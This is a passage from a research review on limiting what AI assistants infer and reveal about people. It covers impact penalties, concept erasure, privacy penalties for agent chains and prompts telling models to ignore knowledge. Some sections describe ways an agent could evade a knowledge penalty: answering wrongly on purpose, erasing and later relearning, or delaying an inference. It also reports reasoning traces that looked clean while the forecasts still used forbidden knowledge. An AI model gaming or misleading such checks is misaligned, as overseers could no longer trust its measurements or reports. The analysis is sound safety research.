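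In experiments A, B and C, the robot takes utensils from the corner cupboard and dishes from the right-hand one, cooks a meal and puts everything away. The human will later want either the utensils or the dishes, and expects to find them where they were. Putting everything in the corner cupboard is quickest for the robot, but the human then loses 7 points if they want the dishes and nothing if they want the utensils. The robot considers both equally likely, so the expected loss is 3.5 points, or about 14 after weighting. The robot loses only 4 points by returning everything to its place, so it does this when given the added reward.

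The researchers compared a robot using their method with one that considers only its own task and another that uses the added reward but assumes the human can see everything. The table shows how many points the human lost because of each robot's behaviour.

| Experiment | Human's situation | Full method | Own task only | Assumes human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wants the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
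| B | Wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | Wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| D | Can't tell that the floor is wet without a sign | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E | Doesn't know about expired food in a cupboard | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The infinite loss in experiment C means the human never finishes the task. In D, the robot's shortest route would knock over a "Wet Floor" sign, and the human would then slip. The full method makes the robot walk around the sign, which loses it 2 points. A robot that assumes the human can see the wet floor without the sign has no reason to protect it.

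Experiment E is the closest to an inferential side effect, because the harm comes from a true belief. The human only needs something from the fridge. If the robot leaves the right-hand cupboard open, the human sees that there is food inside but can't see that it has expired. The human loses 3 points on the detour and another 5 by getting sick from the food. With the full method, the robot uses a step to close the door.

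A penalty on false beliefs would have missed this if it had applied only to the belief that the cupboard contained food. That belief was harmful because the human didn't also know the expiry date. A person in the robot's place would probably mention the date or throw the food away, but this robot protects the human by keeping them ignorant. The same reward could teach a more capable agent to hide true information whenever it predicts that people would use it badly, and that prediction might be wrong.

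An agent that hides information may still share the goals of the people it helps. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* presents an analysis in which even assistants that perfectly share people's goals must sometimes obstruct some information to communicate something more important. The robot in the kitchen closes the door for a different reason, since it is not trying to communicate.

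All five results come from one small kitchen, and the researchers wrote the possible human behaviours by hand, so the experiments show that the added reward works when the robot already has a good idea of what people might do. An earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), suggests that a robot could work out these behaviours itself by sampling goals the human might have and simulating someone pursuing them, as long as it knows what the human can observe and both have equivalent actions available.

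The method penalises the robot for giving someone a false belief only if the belief lowers that person's expected return. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some people consider false beliefs bad in themselves. They also find it hard to represent a person whose goal is to learn something, such as where an object is. They propose modelling beliefs explicitly and suggest that a language model might one day predict what people would believe in a given situation. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability*, by Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, develops a related approach in which an agent chooses its actions to optimise the information an observer receives.

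The added reward might discourage the assistant from ordering drinks that reveal Anna's pregnancy, but the formula would first have to combine the other guests' observations with Anna's return. In the kitchen, the person who learns something is also the one who suffers, whereas at the dinner the other guests would learn about the pregnancy and Anna would bear the consequences. The changed formula would still miss a conclusion that the assistant forms and keeps to itself, since that changes neither what people have seen nor the state of the restaurant. The kitchen robot can't have this problem because it sees everything from the start and has nothing left to infer.

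### A penalty on off-task answers

The missing counterpart is a penalty on what the agent itself learns. The version below is an illustration, not a published proposal. It charges the agent for becoming better at answering off-task questions, meaning questions whose answers its task doesn't require:

score = task reward − λ · average gain in accuracy on the off-task questions

Suppose the designers choose two questions about a guest, whether she is pregnant and whether she is about to resign. They train the assistant on invented inboxes in which each answer is "yes" half the time, so an assistant that has read nothing is right about each 50% of the time. The assistant can plan the dinner from the user's calendar or from the whole inbox.

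| Source | Task reward | Accuracy on pregnancy | Accuracy on resignation | Average gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Inbox | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.0 − 0.35λ |

The assistant chooses the calendar when 0.9 is greater than 1.0 − 0.35λ, or when λ is above 0.1/0.35 (about 0.29). Below that, the slightly better booking outweighs the guest's privacy.

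This fits Krakovna and colleagues' general template for impact penalties, a weighted sum of changes in various "sources of value". In relative reachability the sources are states, and in attainable utility preservation they are goals. Here they are questions, and only gains count. Researchers more often reward agents for gathering information, as in *Learning to Explore in POMDPs with Informational Rewards*, which concerns agents that can't see everything relevant to their task. The illustration instead penalizes agents for gathering information the task doesn't need.

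Measuring the assistant's accuracy is as hard as any other test of what a model has inferred. A direct question may prompt the model to make the inference, and a probe may produce the inference itself rather than detect one the model has already made.

### Baselines, questions and forgetting

Even if accuracy could be measured perfectly, the penalty in the illustration would have most of the problems that Lindner and colleagues describe for physical penalties. One is the choice of baseline. If the designers compare the assistant's accuracy with what it was at the start, the assistant is also penalized for things people tell it. If the user mentions in passing that Anna is pregnant, the penalty rises, so the assistant would do better to avoid the user's messages, which is equivalent to taking the sushi off the belt.

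Comparing the assistant with one that did nothing solves this, since the user's message would have arrived anyway. But many assistants load emails automatically. If the whole inbox would be loaded even when the assistant did nothing, the assistant receives no penalty for anything it would routinely learn from it. Similarly, Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving a car receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it if doing nothing would have led to a crash.

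Choosing questions is harder than choosing auxiliary goals. Random goals worked in the gridworlds because most depended on the same few abilities. Random questions about an inbox would probably have less in common. They might roughly measure how much the assistant had read, but it could answer most of them without connecting the clues about Anna. Adding more questions also weakens the penalty unless the designers raise λ. With 98 more questions that the inbox doesn't help to answer, the average gain falls from 0.35 to 0.007, and λ has to exceed about 14 before the assistant prefers the calendar.

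Accuracy also understates what an assistant learns about rare facts. If only 10% of guests were pregnant, an assistant that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. In the example with ten possible inboxes, reading the inbox would raise its accuracy only to 98%, even though one inbox in ten would raise its estimate of the probability that a guest is pregnant from 10% to 90%. The illustration therefore uses inboxes in which half the answers are "yes".

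A plain average also gives every question the same weight. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of its waste. It may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. The same could happen with questions. Suppose that two sources are equally useful for the booking and the list has ten questions. One source raises accuracy on four questions about the guests' favourite films from 0.5 to 0.9, an average gain of 0.16 across the list. The other raises accuracy on whether Anna is pregnant from 0.5 to 1, and the assistant chooses it because the average gain is only 0.05.

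Designers could correct this by weighting the penalty more heavily for medical questions than for questions about films. But they would then have to decide which knowledge is harmful, and impact penalties appealed largely because they seemed to avoid such decisions. Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about physical effects. Designers can build values into the penalty, but how to specify those values remains an open problem.

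The right λ depends on how capable the assistant is. Suppose a stronger model can infer more from the calendar, with an average gain of 0.25, while its gain from the inbox is still 0.35. The calendar now scores 0.9 − 0.25λ, so the assistant prefers it only if λ is above 1. At λ = 0.5, the weaker model chose the calendar, but the stronger one chooses the inbox, by 0.825 to 0.775. It can infer so much from either source that using the calendar offers little protection. If λ is above 3.6, it reads neither and books nothing. Lindner and colleagues expect a similar problem with penalties for physical impact, since an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions in detail will find that almost everything it does has some impact.

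When the penalty applies to knowledge rather than vases, offsetting could mean deliberate forgetting. Suppose the designers measure accuracy only at the end and compare it with that of an assistant that did nothing. The assistant can read the inbox, make the better booking and then erase what it learned. Its accuracy returns to 0.5, so it incurs no penalty, scores 1.0 and prefers reading the inbox for any value of λ.

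It may be good for the assistant to forget Anna's pregnancy after the booking. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between undoing the result of a task, which is usually bad, and undoing something that was only a means to it. For example, an agent that goes shopping should close the front door behind it. Forgetting the pregnancy is like closing the door, whereas forgetting the booking would be like putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. But forgetting does not undo anything the assistant has already done with the conclusion, such as ordering drinks that reveal it.

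A stepwise baseline removes the incentive to forget, because the assistant is penalised when it learns something and erasing it does not reverse the penalty. If losses in accuracy were also penalised, as attainable utility preservation penalises losses in ability, erasing would add another 0.35λ and the assistant would do better to remember. It might be better to penalise every step on which the assistant still knows more than it would have known by doing nothing. The penalty for reading the inbox would then be 0.35λ if the assistant forgot after one step and 3.5λ if it remembered for ten. This would favour quick deletion while still penalising the assistant for reading the inbox.

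However, the penalty depends on measured accuracy, so the assistant could also reduce it by giving wrong answers on purpose. Turner's 2018 forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early proposal for attainable utility preservation, lists several ways an agent might evade a penalty on physical effects. One is to delay an effect until the penalty no longer applies. An assistant could do this by copying Anna's emails into its notes without connecting them. Its accuracy would stay at 0.5 while the designers were measuring, and it could infer the pregnancy afterwards.

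## Can a penalty on information limit what a model concludes?

If designers penalise the information in an assistant's internal state, the assistant gains less by giving deliberately wrong answers, because the designers read the state directly. Researchers call this method censoring and have used it since at least 2016, mostly to stop image and text classifiers from revealing race, gender or identity.

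### How censoring works

Censoring treats a model as two parts. An encoder turns the input x into a representation z (a list of numbers), and a classifier predicts the task's answer y from z. The goal is a z that predicts y well but reveals little about a sensitive attribute s. In the dinner example, x is the inbox, y is the right booking and s is whether Anna is pregnant.

One form of censoring is a game against a third network, the discriminator, which predicts s from z. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, write it as

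min over encoder and classifier, max over discriminator, of the average of [γ · log p(s|z) − log p(y|z)]

Here p(s|z) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true value of the attribute, and p(y|z) is the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise p(s|z), and adjusts the encoder and classifier to lower p(s|z) and raise p(y|z). The weight γ sets how much hiding the attribute counts compared with doing the task.

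The other form has no opponent and puts everything into one objective:

maximise I(z;y) − β · I(z;x) − λ · I(z;s)

The first term adds 1 to the score for each bit z carries about the right answer. The second subtracts β for each bit z keeps about the input, whatever it concerns, and the third subtracts λ for each bit about the sensitive attribute. Suppose one representation of the inbox holds 1 bit about the booking, 20 bits about the inbox as a whole and 0.47 bits about the pregnancy, while another holds 0.9, 5 and 0.1. With no penalties, the first representation scores higher, by 1 to 0.9. With β = 0.01 and λ = 1, the first scores 1 − 0.2 − 0.47 = 0.33 and the second 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.75. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation.

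### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov used both forms to study overlearning, the tendency of models to learn attributes that their purpose doesn't require. They trained a small network to predict gender from about 23,000 photographs of faces, then trained a second network to predict race from the first one's last internal layer. The second network was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data, so the gender label could not explain this. When they trained four gender networks, each on faces of a single, different race, the race predictions were still right 61% to 62% of the time.

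As with any probe, the second network might have made the inference itself. Another of their tests partly addresses this. They built race classifiers on top of the gender network's early layers, using 2% to 10% as many images as the original training set. These classifiers were 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate than ones trained from scratch on the same images, so the gender network had apparently made some of the inference, but not much of it.

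Censoring had mixed results. The table shows three of their seven tests.

| Task (attribute to hide) | Attribute: guessing | Attribute: uncensored | Attribute: adversarial game | Attribute: information penalty | Task: uncensored | Task: adversarial game | Task: information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face (race) | 43% | 62% | 53% | 53% | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene (type of scene) | 1% | 31% | 13% | 2% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
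| Identity of a face (whether two faces share a photo) | 69% | 88% | 70% | 82% | 77% | 52% | 30% |

Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot suppress overlearned information. The third row supports this conclusion, since both methods badly reduced task accuracy and the information penalty barely hid the attribute. The second row does not support it, because the information penalty cut leakage from 31.0% to 2.3% while task accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The task's answer alone could account for all the remaining leakage, since someone told only whether a scene was indoors could guess its type up to 2.7% of the time, twice the rate for blind guessing.

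They also trained a network to convert censored representations back into something like uncensored ones. On the faces, this raised the accuracy for race after the adversarial game from 53% to 59%, close to the original 62%. On the scenes, it raised accuracy after the information penalty only from 2.3% to 3.1%. So whether censoring works depends heavily on the task, the attribute and the method.

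Increasing the penalty often didn't help. In the race test, a larger γ sometimes made race easier to predict, perhaps because the discriminator came to dominate the training. The effect also depends on which layer is penalised. In a further test with photographs of 500 people, censoring the last layer of a gender network left its earlier layers useful for identifying individuals. Censoring the first layer largely prevented this, but it reduced gender accuracy by 1.7 points at a moderate setting and by 45 points at the strongest. Similarly, penalising a statement in a model's reasoning trace may remove the statement but leave the conclusion in the model's internal state.

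### Erasing a concept after training

These networks were tiny by current standards, and censoring them required retraining. Newer methods, known as concept erasure, edit the activations of a trained model. The best known is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), introduced by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). It provably prevents linear classifiers, such as linear probes, from detecting the erased concept.

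The guarantee rests on a simple fact. A linear reader's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. If pregnant and non-pregnant guests have the same average activation, every linear reader gives both groups the same average score, and none can predict pregnancy with a lower expected error than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds, so equal averages are exactly what an eraser has to produce. Their formula for an activation h is

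r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − average h)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part that lies along the difference between the groups' averages, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the activations removes that difference while changing them as little as possible. A linear reader then has zero bits of usable information about which group an activation belongs to.

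Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT, an early language model from Google, using short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After the edit, linear classifiers could do no better than chance on gender, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also edited every layer of larger models, starting from the first because each edit changes what later layers receive. Erasing parts of speech (such as noun and verb) from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing an equal number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Erasure can therefore harm performance much more when the task needs the erased concept.

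LEACE doesn't remove information that only a nonlinear reader can extract. In the earlier example of Anna's friends and their colour code, "green" is equally common whether or not she is pregnant, and so is each version of the email that explains the code. The averages already match, so LEACE would leave both clues in place for a later layer to combine. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much better a nonlinear reader can do than a linear one after LEACE. They tested four vision models on 85 pairs of celebrity face attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the secret. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a reader gives a higher score to a random face with the secret attribute than to a random face without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear reader scored exactly 0.5. On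 new faces it scored about 0.54 to 0.55, and a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90.

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical edit could block nonlinear readers in general without destroying other information, partly because a representation could hold a fact in encrypted form. For a single labelled attribute, two methods from 2026 have come closer to doing this than the conjecture suggests. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) penalise a measure of dependence that also picks up nonlinear patterns and is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. Their method, Obliviator, changes the representation over several rounds because a single large step tends to destroy useful information. In their main comparisons, Obliviator brought prediction of the attribute close to chance, while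 the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above chance. Task performance fell less on representations from more capable models, where gender and profession are apparently more separate.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the cost again. Their encoder compresses an activation into z, and a decoder then rebuilds the activation from z and the attribute's true value. Training minimises

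reconstruction error + λ · dependence between z and the attribute

Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, z doesn't need to carry it and can keep everything else. On the BERT biographies, this reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept profession accuracy at 74%. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was 61% at the same level of erasure, even when the method used the profession labels. On Llama representations, profession accuracy was higher, at about 81%, but a reader could still identify gender 63% of the time.

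These results make Song and Shmatikov's general pessimism look outdated. A developer with enough labelled examples can now hide one attribute in a fixed set of representations fairly well, at least from the readers that researchers have tried. This does less to control what an assistant concludes. In their main tests, both Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues edited a language model's output and left the model itself unchanged. An assistant that still had Anna's emails could work out the pregnancy again at its next step, unless the edit applied throughout the model every time it ran.

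### When the task itself gives the attribute away

Simai and colleagues' mathematical guarantee assumes that the attribute is statistically independent of everything else worth keeping. This assumption fails in Anna's case because the assistant needs her request for no wine and no raw fish to make the booking, and that request is evidence of pregnancy.

He and colleagues studied this problem in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the secret was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

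Suppose a score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE has to make these averages equal, and the simplest way is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube. Images that show a collapsed lung then score 0.23 if they have a tube and 1 if they don't, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether there is a tube. He et al. prove that whenever the task and the attribute are associated, no edit can hide the attribute from linear readers both across the whole population and among cases with the same answer, unless it also removes what linear readers need for the task.

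They therefore changed LEACE to erase only the differences that remain among images with the same diagnosis. These differences are the linear part of the leftover information I(Z;S|Y) discussed earlier. The table gives AUROC scores for representations from a model trained on chest X-rays.

| Measure | No erasure | LEACE | Modified LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear reader | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
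| Detecting a tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear or neural reader | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Ordinary LEACE removed far more of what the task needed, yet hid the tube no better from someone who knew the diagnosis. Most of that loss came from hiding what the diagnosis would have suggested anyway. Neither version hid the tube well, because a neural network could still find it. The modified version also offers little benefit when the hidden attribute is only weakly linked to the task. Across the 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them loosely associated, its advantage was too small to pass the statistical test that He and colleagues set in advance.

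In the dinner example, then, a designer who insists on an internal state with no trace of the pregnancy will also lose some of the information the booking needs. A more reasonable goal is a state that reveals no more than Anna's two requests do.

### A penalty for chains of agents

Many systems now divide a job among several agents, each of which passes its output to the next. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply an information penalty to such chains. Agent i receives the previous agent's output, some public or task-related input Dᵢ and a secret Sᵢ that only it can see, and it produces an output Oᵢ. Training minimises

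task loss + sum over i of βᵢ · I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ)

so each agent pays for what its output reveals about its own secret.

To estimate the mutual information, they train another network, called a critic, for each agent. The critic gives a score T to a pair consisting of an output and a secret. Some pairs are real, and others combine an output with a secret shuffled in from a different case. The estimate is

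average T over real pairs − ln(average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

If the output always names a secret that is equally likely to be yes or no, every real pair matches and half of the shuffled pairs do. A critic can give matching pairs a score t and mismatched ones a hugely negative score. The estimate is then t − ln(½eᵗ) = ln 2, or one bit, which is the correct value. If the output is unrelated to the secret, real and shuffled pairs look alike and no critic can reliably raise the estimate above zero. Training adjusts the critic to raise the estimate and the agents to lower it, so this is another adversarial game. It has the familiar problem that a low estimate may only mean the critic was too weak to find the leak.

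Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested chains of two to five small language models on medical and financial questions. The secrets were mostly technical, such as private prompts and internal routing information. With 7-billion-parameter Llama models on the medical questions, the penalty cut the average estimated leakage from 0.49 to 0.06 for two agents and from 1.05 to 0.14 for five. The failure rate of an attacker trained to guess the secrets rose from 42% to 81% with two agents and from 21% to 70% with five. Success on ordinary questions fell by six points for both chain lengths.

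A third benchmark, PrivacyLens, tests whether an agent's final action reveals private details. For two small Qwen models from Alibaba, the leakage rate fell from 61% to 25% after training. The paper reports that overall success, meaning a helpful action that leaks nothing, rose from 12% to 65%. But it defines that measure as the share of helpful actions times the share of sensitive cases without a leak. For the untrained system, this is 0.90 × 0.39, or 35% rather than 12%, which makes the improvement somewhat less than a doubling.

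The paper's theoretical result is a limit on how much the last output can reveal about all the secrets together. If agent i leaks at most εᵢ bits about its own secret, then for N agents

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ sum over i of 2^(N−i) · εᵢ

If three agents each leak 0.1 bits, the limit is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 bits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri take this as a sign that leakage grows exponentially along a chain and that early agents matter most.

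The doubling comes from the way they add up the terms. Their proof assumes that the secrets are independent of each other and that each agent learns about earlier secrets only through the output it receives. Under those assumptions, one can start with the last agent's secret and work backwards:

I(O₃; S₁, S₂, S₃) = I(O₃; S₃) + I(O₃; S₁, S₂ | S₃) ≤ 0.1 + I(O₂; S₁, S₂)

The inequality holds because O₃ can't contain any information about the first two secrets that wasn't already in O₂. Applying the same step to O₂ gives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 bits. The true limit is the unweighted sum of the individual leaks. The experiments don't show exponential growth either. The leakage that rose with chain length was the average amount each agent revealed about its own secret, which isn't the quantity in the theorem.

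The assumptions also exclude an ordinary situation in which the limit is far too low. Suppose a restaurant has two set menus, one of which is safe in pregnancy, and each is equally likely to be the default. Agent 1 knows whether Anna is pregnant (S) and which menu is the default (D). It tells agent 2 only whether to keep the default or switch. Agent 2, which also knows the default, places the order.

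| Anna is pregnant (S) | Default menu (D) | Agent 1's message | Agent 2's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Safe | Keep | Safe |
| Yes | Ordinary | Switch | Safe |
| No | Safe | Switch | Ordinary |
| No | Ordinary | Keep | Ordinary |

Agent 1's message is S XOR D, so it is "switch" when either Anna is pregnant or the default is safe, but not both. "Switch" is equally likely whether or not she is pregnant, so the message alone reveals nothing about S. Agent 2 has no secret of its own to leak. Both local leaks are therefore zero, and so is the theorem's limit. Yet the order reveals S completely, which is one bit of information if Anna was equally likely to be pregnant or not.

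This does not contradict the theorem, since the proof requires agent 2's output to depend on S only through agent 1's message. Here both agents also know D, so agent 2 can recover something that the message alone doesn't contain, and the proof's inequality I(O₂; S₁) ≤ I(O₁; S₁) fails, with 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Agents in a real system usually do share inputs, such as the user's request or a calendar, so the theorem covers fewer systems than it seems to. The training penalty also misses this case. It would be zero for both agents, because it never compares agent 2's output with agent 1's secret. He and colleagues use the same XOR construction to show that a single representation can be independent of an attribute and still reveal it to anyone who knows the answer to the task.

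### The list of forbidden attributes

Every method that targets an attribute requires someone to name it in advance and supply examples labelled with it. Song and Shmatikov call this a blacklist and point out that the training data must also include cases with the attribute. When every face in their gender network's training set belonged to one racial group, nobody could have censored race, yet the network's features still revealed it almost as well as before. LEACE and its successors need the same labels, and the penalty for chains of agents requires knowing each agent's secret.

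A censoring penalty needs the kind of list that impact penalties were meant to avoid. A short list is often still useful. For an assistant that reads email, it would obviously include health, religion and sexual orientation, and developers could write fictional inboxes to supply the labels. But a list that covered pregnancy would still miss Anna's plan to resign, her debts or her quarrel with her sister.

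The β term in the information objective avoids a list by charging for every bit kept about the input. It cannot tell useful bits from intrusive ones, however, and Song and Shmatikov found that raising β could stop a network from learning its task at all. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, examined a more careful version of the idea. They ask for a representation z that helps with the task but reveals no more about any other attribute than the task's answer y already does. For every attribute S, the requirement is

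(chance of guessing S from z and y) / (chance of guessing S from y alone) ≤ 2^γ

where a γ of zero means that z adds nothing. They measure usefulness in the same way, as the logarithm of how much z improves guesses about y. Their theorem states that usefulness can never exceed γ. If z raises accuracy on the task from 50% to 90%, its usefulness is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. There must then be some attribute that an observer can guess 1.8 times as often with z as from the answer alone.

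The theorem applies when the right answer is always somewhat uncertain, as it is for subjective labels such as whether a face is attractive. If the input determines the answer, z can be the answer itself and reveal nothing more. The theorem also doesn't identify the attribute that leaks, which might be one nobody minds revealing.

In Stadler and colleagues' main experiment, though, the leaked attribute was often one that people would mind having inferred. Using about 13,000 photographs of faces and 12 attributes, they trained networks to predict one attribute and checked what else the learned features revealed. For every task, the features improved guesses about at least one other attribute by more than they improved guesses about the attribute the network was trained to predict. For example, a network trained to recognise smiling made it easier to guess whether the person was white. When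 they censored the attribute that leaked most, that leak shrank, but another attribute then exceeded the threshold.

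## Can a model be told not to know something?

A user can instruct a model in one sentence, without the labelled examples and access to training that censoring it requires. Anna's friend could tell the assistant to ignore anything in the inbox that hints at a guest's health. This might keep the assistant from mentioning the pregnancy. It might also make the assistant book the table it would have booked without knowing, or even stop it from connecting the clues, though both are harder to achieve and to check. Even keeping the assistant from mentioning the pregnancy can fail, since the reasoning models that Green and colleagues tested wrote private data in their traces despite an instruction to use placeholders.

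### Simulated and true ignorance

Some of the best evidence comes from research on forecasting. To test how well a model predicts events, researchers can wait for new events, which may take years, or ask about past ones, which the model may have read about during training. Some therefore ask about past events and tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this simulated ignorance in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. True ignorance is the state of a model whose training data ended before the event.

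They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before any model's training data ended, so every model had probably seen the answers. The other 276 resolved too late for any of them. Each model estimated the probability p of each event, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The researchers then calculated a Brier score:

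Brier score = (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the models' scores on the two groups of questions, leaving a difference of roughly 0.07. If it had worked, the scores would have been about the same. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models learn heavily reported events more thoroughly. The failure was sometimes obvious, as when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, gave a probability of 100%, and cited the ratification votes in Turkey and Hungary.

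To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models with different training cutoffs. The cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 is September 2024, and the cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, is around the end of that year. Events in the last quarter of 2024 therefore fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On the same questions about that quarter, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2 was not the better forecaster in general, since it scored 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21 on questions that neither model could have seen answered. Each model's scores also got sharply worse at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date.

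DeepSeek-V3.2 may have drawn on memorized outcomes, or only on greater knowledge of the weeks leading up to them. The instruction excluded both, so either way the model used information it should have ignored.

Early human predictions on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so people found the two groups about equally hard. The paper contrasts this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models. The larger figure seems to come from runs without the instruction, because the paper's other results show a gap about half that size when the models were given the instruction. That smaller gap is still about six times the human one.

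A model's reasoning can appear free of such leaks even when its forecasts show signs of them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check reasoning traces for contradictions and for references to events after the cutoff. It found no later events in 98.8% of traces from the three models trained specifically to reason, compared with 98.2% from the other six. Yet the reasoning models' forecasts showed a larger gap between simulated and true ignorance, at 0.097 compared with 0.067. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, the gaps were 0.086 and 0.064.

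Li and colleagues think that training rewards the reasoning models both for correct answers and for respectable arguments, so they learn to construct an argument for an answer they already have. They did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the reasoning models remember more outcomes and so have more to suppress. The comparison also involves only nine models, and the two groups differ only slightly in how often their traces looked clean. For anyone who monitors traces, that difference matters less than the fact that nearly all the traces in both groups looked clean, even though both groups' forecasts reflected later events.

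An earlier test helps to explain where such instructions fail. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports how three models responded when instructed to act as if their knowledge ended earlier. When asked directly about a fact that had changed, such as who the American president is, they gave the older answer about 82.5% of the time. They succeeded only 19.2% of the time on questions that depend on a later event without mentioning it. For example, a model whose knowledge supposedly ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it can't know that a pandemic will postpone them to 2021. Anna's pregnancy would affect a booking in the same indirect way, since nobody asks the assistant whether she is pregnant.

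Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time, while two models that answered without reasoning did so 13% to 20% of the time. These questions differ from the forecasting task, where the results seem to conflict with these. A model that reasons about the Olympics can notice that the delay depends on the pandemic and undo that one step, but a forecast about a war draws on many facts at once, and it is less obvious which to remove.

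Reasoning does not always help even on the indirect questions. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success on them from about 50% to 25%. Success rose to 66% when the prompt instead had the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years before answering. Across the three models they tested, the best prompts still failed on 29% to 41% of these questions.

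Success rates also depend heavily on the test. Given the same instruction, and counting any changed answer as a success, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the indirect questions in the earlier study and 57% of those in the version by Asai and colleagues, who kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. A figure such as 19.2% is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would follow such an instruction in practice.

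### Predicting one's own blind answer

A forecasting test has to compare different questions, because nobody can remove knowledge of an election from a model already trained on text about it. When a fact is in the prompt, researchers can ask the same question with and without it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this comparison to check whether a model can predict what it would have decided without being given someone's race and gender.

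The researchers used 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. For each one, they described the person with every combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts. Another 65 blind prompts left out race and gender and called the person "they". The researchers measured each answer in logits, here the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A value of 0 means that both are equally likely, and 3 means that "yes" is about 20 times as likely as "no".

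The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the same model's blind answer.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blind answers, and asking directly for the blind answer moved them furthest. For GPT-4.1, a distance of 3.85 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 47, and 9.24 logits by a factor of about 10,000.

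The instructions reduced the differences between demographic groups, though not completely. But a model can reduce these differences without deciding as if it didn't know the applicants' demographics. For example, a lender who responded to a warning about discrimination by approving every application would treat all groups equally, but would not be deciding as if the applications were anonymous. Qwen2.5-7B became more inclined to say "yes" after each of the first three instructions. In other cases, the models overcorrected. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits by default, but favoured women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing.

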